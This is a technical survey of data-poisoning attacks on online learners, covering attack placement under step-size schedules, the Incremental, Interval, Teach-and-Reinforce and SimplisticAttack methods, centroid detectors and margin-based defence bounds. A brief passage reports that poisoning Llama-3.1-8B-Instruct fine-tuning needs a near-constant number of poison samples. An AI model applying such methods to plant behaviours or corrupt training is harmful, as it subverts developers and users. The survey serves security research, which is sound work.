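The position weights support the claim about fast decay, since the heaviest block of 40 examples makes up 38% of the final model under fast decay and 18 to 19% under the other two schedules. They only partly support the comparison between objectives. Averaged over all 400 models, the best block of 40 contributes about 9% under the constant schedule, half its share of the final model. The average is about 21% under slow decay and about 48% under fast decay, both higher than the shares of the final model.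 Under these two decaying schedules, the limits on error rates are a more likely reason why attacks on the whole series did less damage.

### What the formula leaves out

The curvature of the logistic loss varies and depends partly on the poison. An altered example in a corner of the feasible box, with 50 features of size 1, adds up to 12.5 to the curvature along its own direction if it lies on the decision boundary. Under fast decay, the second update has a step of 0.125, so it multiplies an earlier disturbance in that direction by $1 - 0.125 \times 12.9$, or about −0.6, which reverses the disturbance instead of only shrinking it. The smooth power law therefore fails for the first few updates, which matter most under this schedule.

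The assumption of equal gradients also fails, because the logistic update shrinks as the model's score moves toward the poisoned label. The tenth poison point in a row therefore moves the model less than the first did, even with a constant step size.

In the worked case, the pre-trained starting classifier still makes up 13 to 18% of the final model under the constant and fast-decay schedules, so the attacker has to outweigh it as well as the clean stream.

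Studies of order effects since 2018 mostly concern much larger models, and they measure something other than poisoning. Security researchers had worked out a simpler case exactly before these studies.

### Running means and centroid detectors

A learner with curvature 1 and steps of $1/t$ computes the running mean of its stream, which weights every example equally. A learner with a constant step computes a moving average that favours recent examples. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, compared the two under attack. Their detector keeps a mean of the network traffic it has accepted and flags any new item further than a fixed radius from that mean. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious item outside the radius, and can only send new items.

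The detector discards items outside the radius, so the attacker has to move the mean in small stages. The best item at each stage lies on the edge of the accepted region, on the line from the current mean toward the target. It moves the mean by the radius times the step size.

If the detector starts with $n$ clean items and remembers everything, its steps shrink as $1/(n+1), 1/(n+2)$ and so on. After $i$ attack items the mean has moved by at most

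$$\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

radii. If the detector weights every new item by a fixed $1/n$, the mean has moved by $i/n$ radii.

The difference grows quickly with the distance to the target. With $n = 100$, moving the mean by three radii takes at least 1,909 attack items under the running mean and 300 under fixed weighting. Moving it by five radii takes at least 14,741 and 500, respectively. Kloft and Laskov credit the result that the number of items grows exponentially under the running mean to Nelson and Joseph, who published it in 2006.

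The linear result is consistent with position weights that shrink geometrically under a constant step, because the attacker in this analysis supplies every item. Each new item lies one radius beyond the current mean, so no update pulls the mean back. Earlier pushes fade only when clean data arrive. In a second model, Kloft and Laskov let each item come from the attacker with probability $\nu$ and otherwise from normal traffic. Averaging their update equation shows that the mean can then drift by at most $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii in expectation, which is about a twentieth of a radius for an attacker with 5% of the traffic and a full radius for one with half. This calculation assumes that the detector accepts all the normal traffic even after the mean has moved.

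The number of attack items needed to shift the running mean a given distance is proportional to $n$, the number of clean items that came first. With 10 clean items instead of 100, a shift of three radii takes 191 attack items, a tenth as many. The running mean therefore resists late poison but is much more exposed to early poison, as fast-decaying schedules are.

Kloft and Laskov also note that a detector that keeps all its data defeats the purpose of learning online, because normal traffic changes and a mean based on ten years of data barely moves. They looked for a removal rule that would keep the memory finite and the attack slow. If the detector drops the oldest item, a random item or a copy of the mean, the attack's displacement of the mean grows linearly. They expected better results from dropping the item nearest to the new one, since this keeps the remaining data diverse. In simulations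 with a memory of 100 items and 500 attack items, the growth was still linear, and it was faster in higher dimensions. With many dimensions, the rule did worse than fixed weighting. They recommend a larger memory as a compromise, which slows both the attack and the adaptation.

### When an example matters in a deep network

Developers usually train a language model on each text once, in order, with a changing step size (the learning rate). Several groups have studied how much the timing of a text matters, but they all measured ordinary examples rather than poisoned ones.

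In 2024, Wang, Song and colleagues estimated how each training batch affected the final loss of Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of a large text collection. They used the same product of factors as in the chain rule, and divided each batch's score by its learning rate to make batches comparable. This removes the direct effect of the step size, so the scores reflect the size of the gradients and how much later updates erased each batch's effect.

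The scores were very high briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and rose gradually toward the end. A constant-curvature model predicts the late rise, since fewer updates follow the later batches. The early peak occurs because the equal-gradient assumption fails. Gradients are large at the start of training and then shrink rapidly. Wang, Song and colleagues approximate the curvature by products of gradients, so when later gradients are small, later updates also erase less of the earlier updates.

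The pattern was tested by choosing better training batches only at certain times. Doing so in the first 2,000 updates and after update 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout, with less than a fifth of the extra computation. Choosing them only in the first 4% of training gave about half of the gain. The scores are somewhat uncertain because the method assumes plain gradient descent, while such models usually train with a more complicated optimiser.

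*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tests the effect of the step-size schedule more directly. The researchers continued training a 630-million-parameter language model, pretrained on web text, with a fixed amount of mathematical text mixed into more web text. They varied when the mathematical text arrived and measured the final loss on mathematics. With a constant learning rate, placing all the mathematics at the end worked best. With a learning rate that fell linearly throughout the continued training, it was better to start the mathematics earlier and mix it with web text. This reversal held for all three amounts of mathematical text and for a second model with a different architecture.

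The position weights give the same ordering. When the step size declines linearly to zero, its reciprocal grows without limit near the end of the stream, so the weight must fall there. For a step size that starts at 0.005 and reaches zero after 400 updates, with $\mu = 1$, the weight peaks at about example 117. With a longer stream or larger steps, the peak is closer to the end relative to the stream's length.

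The researchers explain their results with a similar simplified model, in which the sum of the learning rates over later mathematical updates determines how much earlier noise remains. They prove that placing all the special data last is optimal under a constant learning rate. This order stops being optimal if the rate falls by more than about 37% over the run and the special data are scarce enough. In their experiments, the best combination kept the learning rate high after the mathematical data began and lowered it only near the end.

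Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled*, give indirect evidence that later updates erase earlier differences. They compared two learning-rate schedules with the same peak, final value and total, whose final losses differed by about 0.005. Swapping the early or middle parts of the schedules left the final loss nearly unchanged, while swapping the late parts closed about 90% of the gap. In another test, they kept the first 70% of six schedules and gave them all the same ending, which closed 42 to 83% of the gap in training loss to their best schedule.

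Their results concern stages of a schedule, so they do not measure the influence of any one example. Their training method also held the size of the model's weights fixed, and the erasure in their analysis depends on the square of the learning rate.

These studies are limited as evidence about poisoning because they report averages over typical text. An attacker would choose atypical text, whose effect later batches may erase more slowly. The experiments with mathematical text come closest to an attacker's problem because they test how to place a fixed amount of special data for the greatest final effect. However, that effect was an improvement, and the special data made up at least 10% of the continued training.

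### Averaging the models

Since vulnerability seemed to come from heavy dependence on a few examples, Wang and Chaudhuri recommended learners that avoid it. Their example is an averaged classifier, which at time $t$ predicts with

$$\frac{2}{t}\sum_{s=t/2}^{t} w_s ,$$

the mean of the models from the second half of the run so far. They conjectured that it would be less vulnerable, did not test it, and listed it as an open question.

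The position-weight formula roughly estimates how much each position matters in the final model. An example's weight in an averaged model is the mean of its weights in the models being averaged. The table shows the largest share that any block of 40 consecutive examples can have in the final classifier, for $\mu = 1$ and a stream of 400 examples. Equal weighting would give each block about 10%.

| Schedule | Last model only | Average of the last 200 models |
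|---|---|---|
| Constant | 18% | 12% |
| Slow decay | 19% | 15% |
| Fast decay | 38% | 41% |

Averaging helps under the constant schedule, where it moves the most influential block of examples from the end of the stream to the middle. It makes fast decay slightly worse, because it includes models from the middle of the run, which depend even more on the first examples than the last model does. A learner with fast decay would do better to increase the constant $\eta_0$, so that later updates have enough effect to dilute the first ones.

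A stream of 400 examples also understates how much averaging helps the constant schedule. With a step of 0.005, the last 200 or so examples dominate the final model however long the stream is, so an attacker who controls the last 4,000 examples of a 40,000-example stream controls almost all of the final model. After averaging, those 4,000 examples make up about 20% of it. The drawback, which Kloft and Laskov found for long memories, is that a classifier averaged over 20,000 updates also takes that long to follow a genuine change in the data.

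## Attacks judged by the final model only

The position weights show roughly where an attacker should strike if only the last model counts. The attacker still has to decide what to put there, and to find the best positions when the curvature is unknown or changes along the stream. Wang and Chaudhuri state both tasks as one constrained optimisation problem. Let $S_{\text{clean}}$ be the clean stream of $T$ examples, $S$ the poisoned stream and $\mathcal{F}$ the feasible set. The semi-online attacker solves

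$$\max_{S\in\mathcal{F}^T} f(w_T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |S\setminus S_{\text{clean}}|\le K,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\left(\nabla\ell(w_t,S_t)+\lambda w_t\right).$$

The attacker's optimization problem has two constraints, the budget and the learner's update rule. In practice the attacker replaces the error rate $f$ with the label-inverted objective, which has a usable gradient.

For a fixed set of positions in the stream, the attacker can run gradient ascent on the features. With 40 poison points and 50 features, this means adjusting 2,000 numbers. The ascent may not find the best values, but the gradient gives a direction at every step. The attacker has no gradient for choosing the positions, and there are about $2\times10^{55}$ ways to pick 40 positions from a stream of 400. Each would need its own ascent, so the attacker can try only a small fraction of them.

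### The Incremental Attack

In each round of the Incremental Attack, the attacker runs the learner through the current stream, computes the gradient for every example in one backward pass, and picks the example $x_i$ with the largest gradient. The attacker then moves that example a small step and projects it back into the feasible set:

$$x_i \leftarrow \text{proj}_{\mathcal{F}}\left(x_i + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

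The rounds continue until the attacker has altered $K$ different examples or reached a maximum number of rounds. In the 2018 experiments, $\epsilon$ started at $\sqrt{d}/100$ and shrank slowly over the rounds.

Altering an example often makes further changes to it more effective. In the two-feature spam filter, a change in the advertising rating moved the first weight about twelve times as far for the mislabelled message as for the genuine one. The attack therefore tends to change one example a great deal before it alters the next.

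This makes the attack slow. Every round requires a full forward and backward pass through the stream and moves one example a little. If each of 40 examples needed 100 rounds, the attacker would make 4,000 passes in each direction. Wang and Chaudhuri also warn that the method can get stuck in local optima. It always picks the example that looks best at the moment, so it can miss a set of positions that would do more damage together.

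The published pseudocode can also get stuck. An example in a corner of the feasible box may have the largest gradient but be unable to move any further. Picking it changes nothing, so the gradients stay the same and every remaining round picks it again. A working version has to skip such examples, and the code used in the experiments probably did, since the attack did well there.

### The Interval Attack

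The Interval Attack considers only runs of $K$ consecutive examples. For each starting position, the attacker performs gradient ascent on all $K$ examples at once, then keeps the run that gives the best objective value. A stream of 400 examples has 361 runs of length 40, and the attacker can test fewer by trying only every fifth or tenth starting position. Each backward pass moves 40 examples instead of one, and Wang and Chaudhuri report that the method is faster than the Incremental Attack.

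A run most strongly affects the models right after it. This helps an attacker who poisons the end of the stream and cares only about the last model, but it is a handicap when all the models count. The restriction to one run can also weaken the attack in the semi-online case. Under slow decay, at the curvature of 0.54 that gives the first 40 and the last 40 examples equal total weight, the first 12 and the last 28 together have about 13% more weight than either block, but the Interval Attack cannot choose that set. This loss is modest, and it disappears under the constant and fast-decay schedules, where all the heaviest positions lie at one end.

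### The 2018 experiment

Wang and Chaudhuri tested the attacks on four two-class problems. One was synthetic, a mixture of two round Gaussians in two dimensions. The others were handwritten 1s against 7s from MNIST, sandals against boots from Fashion-MNIST, and spam against legitimate mail from Spambase. They reduced both sets of images to 50 features by random projection to save running time.

Each stream had 400 examples. The learner started from a logistic regression trained offline on another 400, and the attacker had 200 more for computing the objective. The final model's accuracy was measured on a separate test set and averaged over eight runs. The tests covered all three step-size schedules and a range of budgets.

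They compared the attacks with two simpler ones. The offline attack uses a gradient method that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov published in 2012 for support vector machines trained on fixed data. It produces $K$ new points, which replaced examples at random positions because the length of the stream was fixed. The label-flip attack reverses the labels of the first $K$, last $K$, or $K$ random examples, and they used whichever did best.

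When only the final model counted, the Incremental and Interval Attacks were the most effective overall. The offline and label-flip attacks did worse than the best online attack. Wang and Chaudhuri plotted the accuracies as curves and ranked the attacks in the text without giving numbers, so the experiment is stronger evidence for how the attacks rank than for how much a given budget reduces accuracy.

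The offline baseline ignores the order of the stream and designs its points for another kind of learner, so either difference could explain its weak result. The label-flip baseline is more informative because it can place its changes at the start or end of the stream, as the online attacks do, but does not change the features. The gap between it and the online attacks therefore shows how much the attacker gains by changing the features.

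In the spam filter, flipping the label of the genuine message with features (0.8, −0.5) moves the weights 0.074 in one update, while the mislabelled message with features (1, −1) moves them 0.125. Flipping the label alone achieves about 60% of the possible movement here, and less if the original example has smaller feature values or points in a less harmful direction.

The exception was the Gaussian mixture, on which the online attacks were not highly effective. Wang and Chaudhuri do not explain why, but the small number of features is a likely cause. With a step size of 0.005, the limit of $\eta_t\sqrt{d}$ on a single update is 0.007 for two features and 0.035 for fifty. In two dimensions, every clean example also helps correct the same two weights, so the attacker cannot shift the model in a direction that clean examples rarely correct. When Wang and Chaudhuri counted the attacked positions,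 they used a budget of 160 examples for the mixture, 80 for Spambase and 40 for each of the image sets. The mixture's budget is 40% of the stream, possibly because smaller budgets had little effect.

Unrolling the update rule shows that poison can change the final weights more when the step size decays fast, which is where all the online attacks did the most damage. Suppose the data has 50 features and the attacker puts 40 poison points in corners of the box, at the start of the stream under fast decay and at the end under a constant step size. With the settings for the image data, the points' total contribution to the final weights has length at most about 5 under fast decay and about 1.4 under the constant step size. Both limits assume that the learner is completely wrong about every poison point, so the real contributions are smaller. The gap between the limits also depends on the constants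 in the schedules.

### A straight line to the target model

The 2018 attacks need many passes over the stream and have no guarantee of success. In 2019 Wang and colleagues analysed a much simpler attack, SimplisticAttack, to see how fast an attacker can reach a chosen target model. The learner has a constant step size $\eta$, and its filter discards any example whose feature vector is longer than $R$. The attacker appends all the poison to the end of the clean stream, the position the 2018 experiments favoured for a constant step size.

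Let $w_0$ now be the model at the end of the clean stream, $w^*$ the target and $D$ the distance between them. At each step the attacker submits a point on the line from the current model to the target, with the label +1:

$$x_t=\gamma\,(w^*-w_t),\qquad \gamma=\min\left(\frac{R}{D},\,\frac{1}{\eta}\right).$$

The learner adds $\eta q_t x_t$ to its weights, where $q_t = 1/(1+e^{w_t^\top x_t})$ is the fraction in the logistic update. Subtracting both sides from the target gives

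$$w^*-w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\gamma q_t)\,(w^*-w_t).$$

The model moves along a straight line, and each poison point removes a share $\eta\gamma q_t$ of the remaining distance. The proof then needs a lower limit on that share. If $L$ is the length of the target vector, $w_t^\top(w^*-w_t)$ is never larger than $L^2$, so $q_t$ is never smaller than $q_{\min}=1/(1+e^{\gamma L^2})$. After $K$ points the remaining distance is at most $(1-\eta\gamma q_{\min})^K D$. It falls below a tolerance $\epsilon$ once

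$$K\ge C\log\frac{D}{\epsilon},\qquad C=\frac{1}{-\log(1-\eta\gamma q_{\min})}.$$

Making the tolerance ten times smaller always requires the same number of extra points. The published theorem has $L$ in place of $D$. If the target is the clean model with its signs reversed, $D$ is $2L$, and the correct count is larger than the published one by $C\log 2$.

A filter that limits only the norm of each example cannot stop this attack. The first point has norm at most $R$, and later points get shorter as the model approaches the target, so the filter accepts them all. Wang and colleagues therefore class this filter as a weak defence for every value of $R$. Filters that also restrict the direction of an example can make the target unreachable.

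The constant $C$ determines whether the attack is practical. For small $R$ and a target of length 1, $C$ is roughly $2D/(\eta R)$. Halving the step size or the norm limit doubles the number of poison points. A larger clean model increases $D$, so it also takes more poison points to reverse.

The spam filter with weights (1, −1) shows the difference between the logarithm and the constant. The target is (−1, 1), the step size is 0.1 and the norm limit is $\sqrt2$. The first poison point is equivalent to the mislabelled message with features (1, −1). The table compares SimplisticAttack with the greedy attack, which chooses the length of each point so that the next update brings the weights as close to the target as possible.

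| Result | Points, SimplisticAttack | Points, greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs reversed | about 21 | 15 |
| Within 10% of the target | about 120 | about 48 |
| Within 1% of the target | about 215 | about 54 |
| Exactly on the target | never | about 54 |

The percentages are shares of the target's length. The proof guarantees a distance of at most 10% after 222 points, nearly twice as many as the attack needs. The greedy attack can land exactly on the target because its last point can have whatever length closes the gap. SimplisticAttack keeps $\gamma$ fixed, so each point covers only a share of the remaining distance. The logarithmic number of points is therefore specific to SimplisticAttack, and other attacks may need fewer. SimplisticAttack's speed is easy to prove because the attack is simple, and a defence that fails against it will also fail against stronger attacks.

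An attacker who only wants wrong predictions doesn't need to reach exact weights. A linear classifier without an intercept predicts by the direction of its weights, so a filter with weights (−0.01, 0.01) makes the same mistakes as one with weights (−1, 1). The attacker only has to push the weights past the origin, which is half the distance to the reversed model. Over this half, $q_t$ is at least ½, so the attack needs at most about $2.8L/(\eta R)$ points. In the example this bound is 28 points, and the attack actually takes 21. With a step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would take more than 200.

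In 2019, Wang and colleagues tested the attacks by appending 80 poison points to 400 clean examples of breast cancer data, 100 points to 8,000 clean examples from each of two image sets, and 200 points to 10,000 film reviews. They used a step size of 0.05 for the cancer data and 0.01 for the rest. They measured success by the cosine between the final weights and the clean model's weights with their signs reversed, where 1 means a complete reversal and −1 means no effect.

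When the filter was loose, SimplisticAttack, the greedy attack and a version of the 2018 attack that optimises all the final points together came close to 1 in most cases. The 2018 method usually did best, since it can choose its points more freely. An attack designed for offline learners failed, even though the researchers tried its points in 100 random and two sorted orders and kept the best result.

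When the norm limit was tight, the attacks fell short of the target within their budget. The tightest limit tested, the 10th percentile of the clean examples' lengths, also discards about 90% of the clean data. In a repeat of the test with a step size of 1, the attacks came close to the target even under tight limits. This agrees with $2D/(\eta R)$, since a small $R$ slows the attack and a large $\eta$ speeds it up. A tight norm limit and small steps therefore delay the attacker, but they also slow learning from honest data.

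### What knowledge of the whole stream adds

SimplisticAttack hardly uses the attacker's advance knowledge of the stream. It needs the current weights, the step size, the norm limit and the target. If the poisoned examples come last, the only useful advance knowledge is when the stream ends.

An attacker who misjudges when the stream will end loses part of the poison's effect. With a constant step size of 0.005 and a curvature of 1, 100 clean examples after the poison leave 61% of its effect, and 400 leave 13%. A provider using a constant step size therefore gains some protection by not announcing when it will freeze its model. This matters much less when the step size decays fast, because the attacker then poisons the start of the stream. With the constants used for the image data, a stream four times as long as expected still leaves 71% of the poison's effect.

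When decay is fast, an attacker gains more from knowing the 360 clean examples that come after the poison. These examples correct the weights more in some directions than in others, and a clairvoyant attacker can push the weights in the directions they correct least. However, an attacker with a sample of similar data can estimate most of this information, since it depends on which features are common and not on the exact order of the examples.

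In 2019, Zhang and colleagues used a different task to measure how much an attacker gains from seeing future data. Their attacker misled a clustering algorithm that learned from a stream of 500 numbers. The attacker's score counted both the alterations and the models' distance from the attacker's goal, so lower was better. It was 3,643 without an attack and 1,256 for an attacker who could see the future data. Two attackers who could not see it scored 1,265 and 1,267, less than 1% higher. All of the numbers came from one unchanging distribution, so past data were a good guide to future data. The gap would presumably be larger for mail or market prices, where the data drift.

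### What streams of 400 examples can show

With a constant step size, an attacker does not need a fixed share of the data. Reporting damage against the fraction of altered examples, as the 2018 experiment does, misleadingly suggests otherwise. The last 40 examples account for 18% of the final model however long the stream is, but they are 10% of a stream of 400 and 0.1% of a stream of 40,000. The 2019 experiments are consistent with this, since 100 points after 8,000 clean images are only 1.2% of the stream.

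Under fast decay, the effect of poisoning the start of a stream shrinks slowly as the stream gets longer. If the first 40 examples are poisoned, they make up 38% of the final model after 400 updates and about 12% after 40,000. Their effect falls by a factor of about three while their share of the data falls a hundredfold.

More recent experiments on language models show a similar pattern, though the attacker's aim is different. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested attacks meant to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a particular behaviour during fine-tuning. With a learning rate that fell linearly, changing the amount of clean data barely changed the success of a given number of poisoned examples. With constant learning rates, lower rates required more poison. Poison placed at the end was much less effective under a falling learning rate because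 the last steps were so small. These effects of step size match the position weights. The weak influence of clean data is harder to compare, since ordinary text may do little to correct a specific planted behaviour, whereas clean examples directly oppose an attacker who wants general errors.

The small streams are good evidence about where to attack and which search works, because these results agree with the formulas. They are weaker evidence about absolute damage, because the learners were linear, the problems had two fairly distinct classes, and the attacker could place the 50 projected features of an image anywhere in the box. Some of those points may not correspond to any valid image, so an attacker who has to submit real pictures would have fewer options.

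Requiring poisoned examples to be valid images can greatly reduce an attack's damage. Engstrom and colleagues imposed this requirement in an offline test on CIFAR-10. An earlier attack barely lowered accuracy in their test, though it had done more damage in its inventors' experiments, and they attribute the discrepancy to the requirement. Their own attack met the requirement and, by altering 1,000 of the 40,000 training images, reduced accuracy to below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data.

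## Attacks judged by every model along the way

Under constant and slowly decaying step sizes, an attacker who cares only about the last model poisons the end of the stream, which leaves the earlier models untouched. With a constant step size of 0.005 and a curvature of 1, the last 40 of 400 examples make up only about 1% of the average of the models produced during the stream. An attacker who wants every model to do badly has to poison early examples, and the damage has to last through hundreds of updates on clean examples.

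The attacker must split one budget between these two needs. The table shows the share of the model that comes from poison at three moments, for slow decay, a curvature of 1 and a budget of 40.

| Where the 40 poison points go | After update 40 | After update 200 | After update 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 40 examples | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| First 40 examples | 68% | 14% | 4% |
| First 30, then every 37th | 54% | 13% | 6% |
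| Every 10th | 8% | 9% | 10% |

The effect of poisoning the first 40 examples fades as clean data arrive. Spreading the poison evenly keeps it at about a tenth of the data, which may be too little to cause many mistakes.

### Teach, then reinforce

Wang and Chaudhuri designed the Teach-and-Reinforce Attack for this problem. The attacker spends a share $\alpha$ of the budget on the first $\alpha K$ examples, to teach the learner a bad model. The remaining poison goes on every $s$-th example after that, to keep the bad model in place, with

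$$s = \left\lceil \frac{T-\alpha K}{(1-\alpha)K} \right\rceil .$$

For a stream of 400, a budget of 40 and $\alpha = 0.75$, this gives the third row of the table. Once the positions are fixed, the attacker runs gradient ascent on the features of all the chosen examples together. It does this for $\alpha$ = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and keeps the best result. That takes four ascents, while the Interval Attack needs up to 361. Since $\alpha = 0$ is the even spread, the attack never scores worse than an even spread on the attacker's own objective.

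In the 2018 experiment, Teach-and-Reinforce was the most effective attack overall when the objective covered every model. To save time, this objective was computed on only every tenth model. When the best $\alpha$ differed between data sets, it was usually 0.75 on Spambase and the Gaussian mixture. On the two image data sets, it was 0.25 under a constant step size and 0 under slow decay.

Wang and Chaudhuri conclude that the Incremental Attack gets stuck in local optima in this setting and that Teach-and-Reinforce partly avoids them. A plausible reason is that the largest gradient tends to belong to an early example when the attack is judged on many models. The Incremental Attack can then use up its budget near the start of the stream, before it poisons any of the few examples that strongly affect the late models. Teach-and-Reinforce reserves some of its budget for the late models.

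Two features may help explain why this setting seemed harder to attack than the semi-online one, where only the final model counts. First, the attacker must use one poisoned stream against all 400 models, whereas the semi-online attacker can tailor the stream to a single model. Second, the pre-trained starting classifier protects the early models. Under the constant schedule, at a curvature of 1, the starting classifier still makes up 82% of the model after 40 updates and 37% after 200. The poison can therefore do little to the first few dozen models wherever it is placed, but those models still count toward the score.

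### Poison at positions the attacker did not choose

Teach-and-Reinforce is impossible under the 2019 definition of "fully-online", because the attacker cannot choose the positions or backpropagate through examples that have not arrived. Wang and colleagues also note that the existing methods were too slow for long streams with many features, or needed the whole clean stream.

Their substitute reuses the semi-online attacks. At each allowed position, the attacker

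1. reads the learner's current weights $w_t$,
2. runs a semi-online attack that starts from $w_t$ and aims at a target model with high loss on clean examples,
3. submits the resulting poison point and waits.

The clean examples that follow pull the weights back, and at the next allowed position the attacker starts again from the current weights. Wang and colleagues built three versions, based on SimplisticAttack, the greedy attack and the 2018 gradient-ascent method, and ran them on real data.

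Restarting from the current weights hurts the attacker less than it might seem. Bose and colleagues describe a stream attack as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions with random outcomes, in which the state is the current model and the action is the next poison point. If the clean data come from an unchanging source and only the long-run average counts, an optimal attacker can use a fixed rule that, like the repeated attack, depends only on the current model and not on the time step or the history.

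It is probably not the best such rule, though, because each inner attack is optimized to get close to the target right away, ignoring how quickly clean examples will undo the push. A slightly smaller push in a direction that clean examples rarely correct could do more damage over the whole stream.

How quickly clean examples undo a push depends on the learning task. Wang and colleagues show this with two artificial tasks. In both, the learner starts from zero weights, uses a step size of 1 and discards examples with norm greater than 1. The attacker may insert one poison point for every ten clean examples. In the first task, they let the attacker choose the positions of the poison points freely, to give an upper limit on the damage.

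### One weight: each poison point causes at most one error

In the first task, the input $x$ is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. The model has a single weight $w$ and classifies every clean example correctly when $w$ is positive. The claim is that the attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples.

Every clean example has $yx = 1$, so it raises the weight by $1/(1+e^{w})$. The strongest poison point has $yx = -1$ and lowers the weight by $1/(1+e^{-w})$. Errors can happen only while the weight is at or below zero, so the proof follows one such period from beginning to end.

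A spell begins when a poison point takes a positive weight $w$ to zero or below. The updated weight is $w - 1/(1+e^{-w})$, which increases with $w$ and equals −0.5 at $w = 0$, so the first poison point of a spell leaves the weight no lower than −0.5. While the weight is negative, each further poison point lowers it by less than 0.5 and each clean example raises it by more than 0.5. The weight is therefore positive again by the time the spell contains as many clean examples as poison points. So each spell, and the whole stream, has at most as many errors as poison points.

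The argument holds, with small repairs. The weight is exactly zero when the first clean example arrives, so that example can add one error to the total, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof begins by claiming, falsely, that the weight always stays positive, but the later steps do not use this claim. They also treat $yx = -1$ as the only possible poison, although the filter accepts smaller values. When the weight is at or below zero, those values cannot lower it by more than 0.5 either, so the limit stands. The same reasoning works for any constant step size up to 4.

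The attacker can reach the limit by inserting one poison point after every clean example from the start of the stream. The weight then settles into alternating between about 0.285 and −0.285, and each clean example arrives just after a poison point has made the weight negative. The attack uses up its budget within the first tenth of the clean stream, and the learner makes no errors after that.

An attacker who can insert only one poison point after every ten clean examples achieves almost nothing. At weight $w$, a poison step is $e^{w}$ times as large as a clean step, so one poison point balances ten clean examples when $e^w = 10$, at a weight of about 2.3. One poison point lowers that weight by 0.9. In a run of the update rule, the weight reaches 2.26 after the first ten clean examples, falls to 1.36 after the first poison point, and never comes near zero again.

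### Ten thousand weights: at least half the predictions wrong

The second task has 10,000 features. Each clean input has one non-zero feature, chosen uniformly at random. Its value is 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that value. A clean example therefore raises one weight, by about 0.5 if that weight was near zero, and leaves the others unchanged. The claim is that the attacker can make the learner wrong on at least half of the first million clean examples, with probability above 0.99.

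The attacker inserts a poison point after every ten clean examples. If at least 1,000 weights are zero or positive, the attacker picks 1,000 of them and submits a point labeled +1 with $-1/\sqrt{1000}$, about −0.032, in each of the corresponding features. The point has length 1, the same as a clean example, so the filter accepts it. If fewer than 1,000 weights qualify, the attacker submits a point with all features at zero, which changes nothing.

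The attack works because the filter limits the length of an example but not the number of weights it changes. If a point of length 1 is spread evenly over $m$ features, the absolute values of its features sum to $\sqrt m$. With $m = 1000$ this sum is 31.6, compared with 1 for a clean example. Each change to a weight is small, but this hardly matters because a prediction depends only on the sign of one weight, so a weight of −0.016 causes the same error as a weight of −1.

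The proof keeps track of the sum of all the weights over 100,000 rounds of ten clean examples and one poison point:

- The attacker only pushes weights that are zero or positive, by at most 0.032 at a time. No weight ever falls below −0.032, so the sum never falls below −316.
- The model always scores a non-zero poison point at zero or on the wrong side, so the fraction in the logistic update is at least ½. The sum falls by at least 15.8.
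- Each clean example raises the sum by at most 0.52, so the million clean examples raise it by at most 520,000.

If the attacker submitted non-zero poison in more than 40,000 rounds, the sum would end below 520,000 − 632,000 = −112,000, which is impossible. So in at least 60,000 rounds, fewer than 1,000 of the 10,000 weights were zero or positive when the attacker looked. Clean updates only raise weights, so the same was true throughout the ten clean examples just before. The learner therefore had less than a 10% chance of getting each of these 600,000 clean examples right. The expected number of correct answers among them is below 60,000, and the chance of more than 100,000 is negligible, so at least 500,000 are almost certainly wrong.

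The last step needs a repair. Wang and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random terms is likely to stray from its average. The predictions are not independent, because each model depends on the earlier examples, and whether a round belongs to the 60,000 depends on the clean examples in it. We can fix both problems by counting every moment at which fewer than 1,000 weights are zero or positive, and using the version of the inequality that allows each term to depend on earlier ones. The chance of failure is still far below 0.01.

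The result also understates the attack. A tighter count, using 0.508 instead of 0.52, shows that the attacker needs at most about 32,000 of the 100,000 poison points. The real error rate is probably nearer 90% than 50%, because clean examples raise at most ten weights per round above zero, and once 1,000 are above zero, the attacker needs only about 17 rounds to push most of them back down.

A well-trained starting model would not help much. Suppose every weight began at 1, which gives perfect predictions. A poison point with −0.01 in all 10,000 features lowers every weight by almost 0.01, so about a hundred such points would bring 90% of the weights to zero or below. Only about a thousand clean examples would arrive in that time, too few to correct most weights even once.

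The task setups make both results stronger. The one-weight learner withstands an attacker who can choose any positions, and the attack on 10,000 weights uses regular positions and the current weights, with no knowledge of future examples.

### What makes a stream easy to defend

Most of the gap between the tasks comes from their different margins. The margin $\rho$ is the distance from the decision boundary of the best linear classifier to the nearest clean example. In the one-weight task it is 1. In the 10,000-weight task the best classifier has equal weights, and every clean example lies $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$ from its boundary.

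*Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) surveys results that use the margin $\rho$ to bound the number of mistakes. The Perceptron is an older streaming learner that adds $yx$ to its weights after each mistake and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Novikoff proved in 1962 that on a clean stream it makes at most $(r/\rho)^2$ mistakes, where $r$ is the length of the longest example. This bound is 1 mistake for the one-weight task and 10,000 for the other. The same limits hold for online gradient descent in these two tasks, because it can make a mistake only the first time each feature appears.

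For streams that contain bad examples, the limit becomes

$$\left(\frac{r}{\rho} + \sqrt{L}\right)^2,$$

where $L$ adds up the hinge loss of a good classifier $u$ of length 1 over the examples on which the Perceptron erred. The hinge loss is $\max(0,\, 1 - y\,u^\top x/\rho)$. It is zero for every clean example here, and a poison point of length $r$ aimed straight against $u$ has a loss of $1 + r/\rho$.

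| | One weight | 10,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Margin $\rho$ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ratio $r/\rho$ | 1 | 100 |
| Most errors on a clean stream | 1 | 10,000 |
| Most hinge loss from one poison point | 2 | 101 |
| Clean errors with 10% poison | at most 10% (plus one example) | at least 50% of the first million |

With many poison points, the limit is roughly 2 mistakes per poison point in the one-weight task. One is on the poison point itself, which leaves about one clean error per poison point and agrees with the result for online gradient descent. In the 10,000-weight task, the limit is roughly 100 mistakes per poison point. If there is one poison point for every ten clean examples, this is more mistakes than there are examples, so the limit doesn't rule out any attack.

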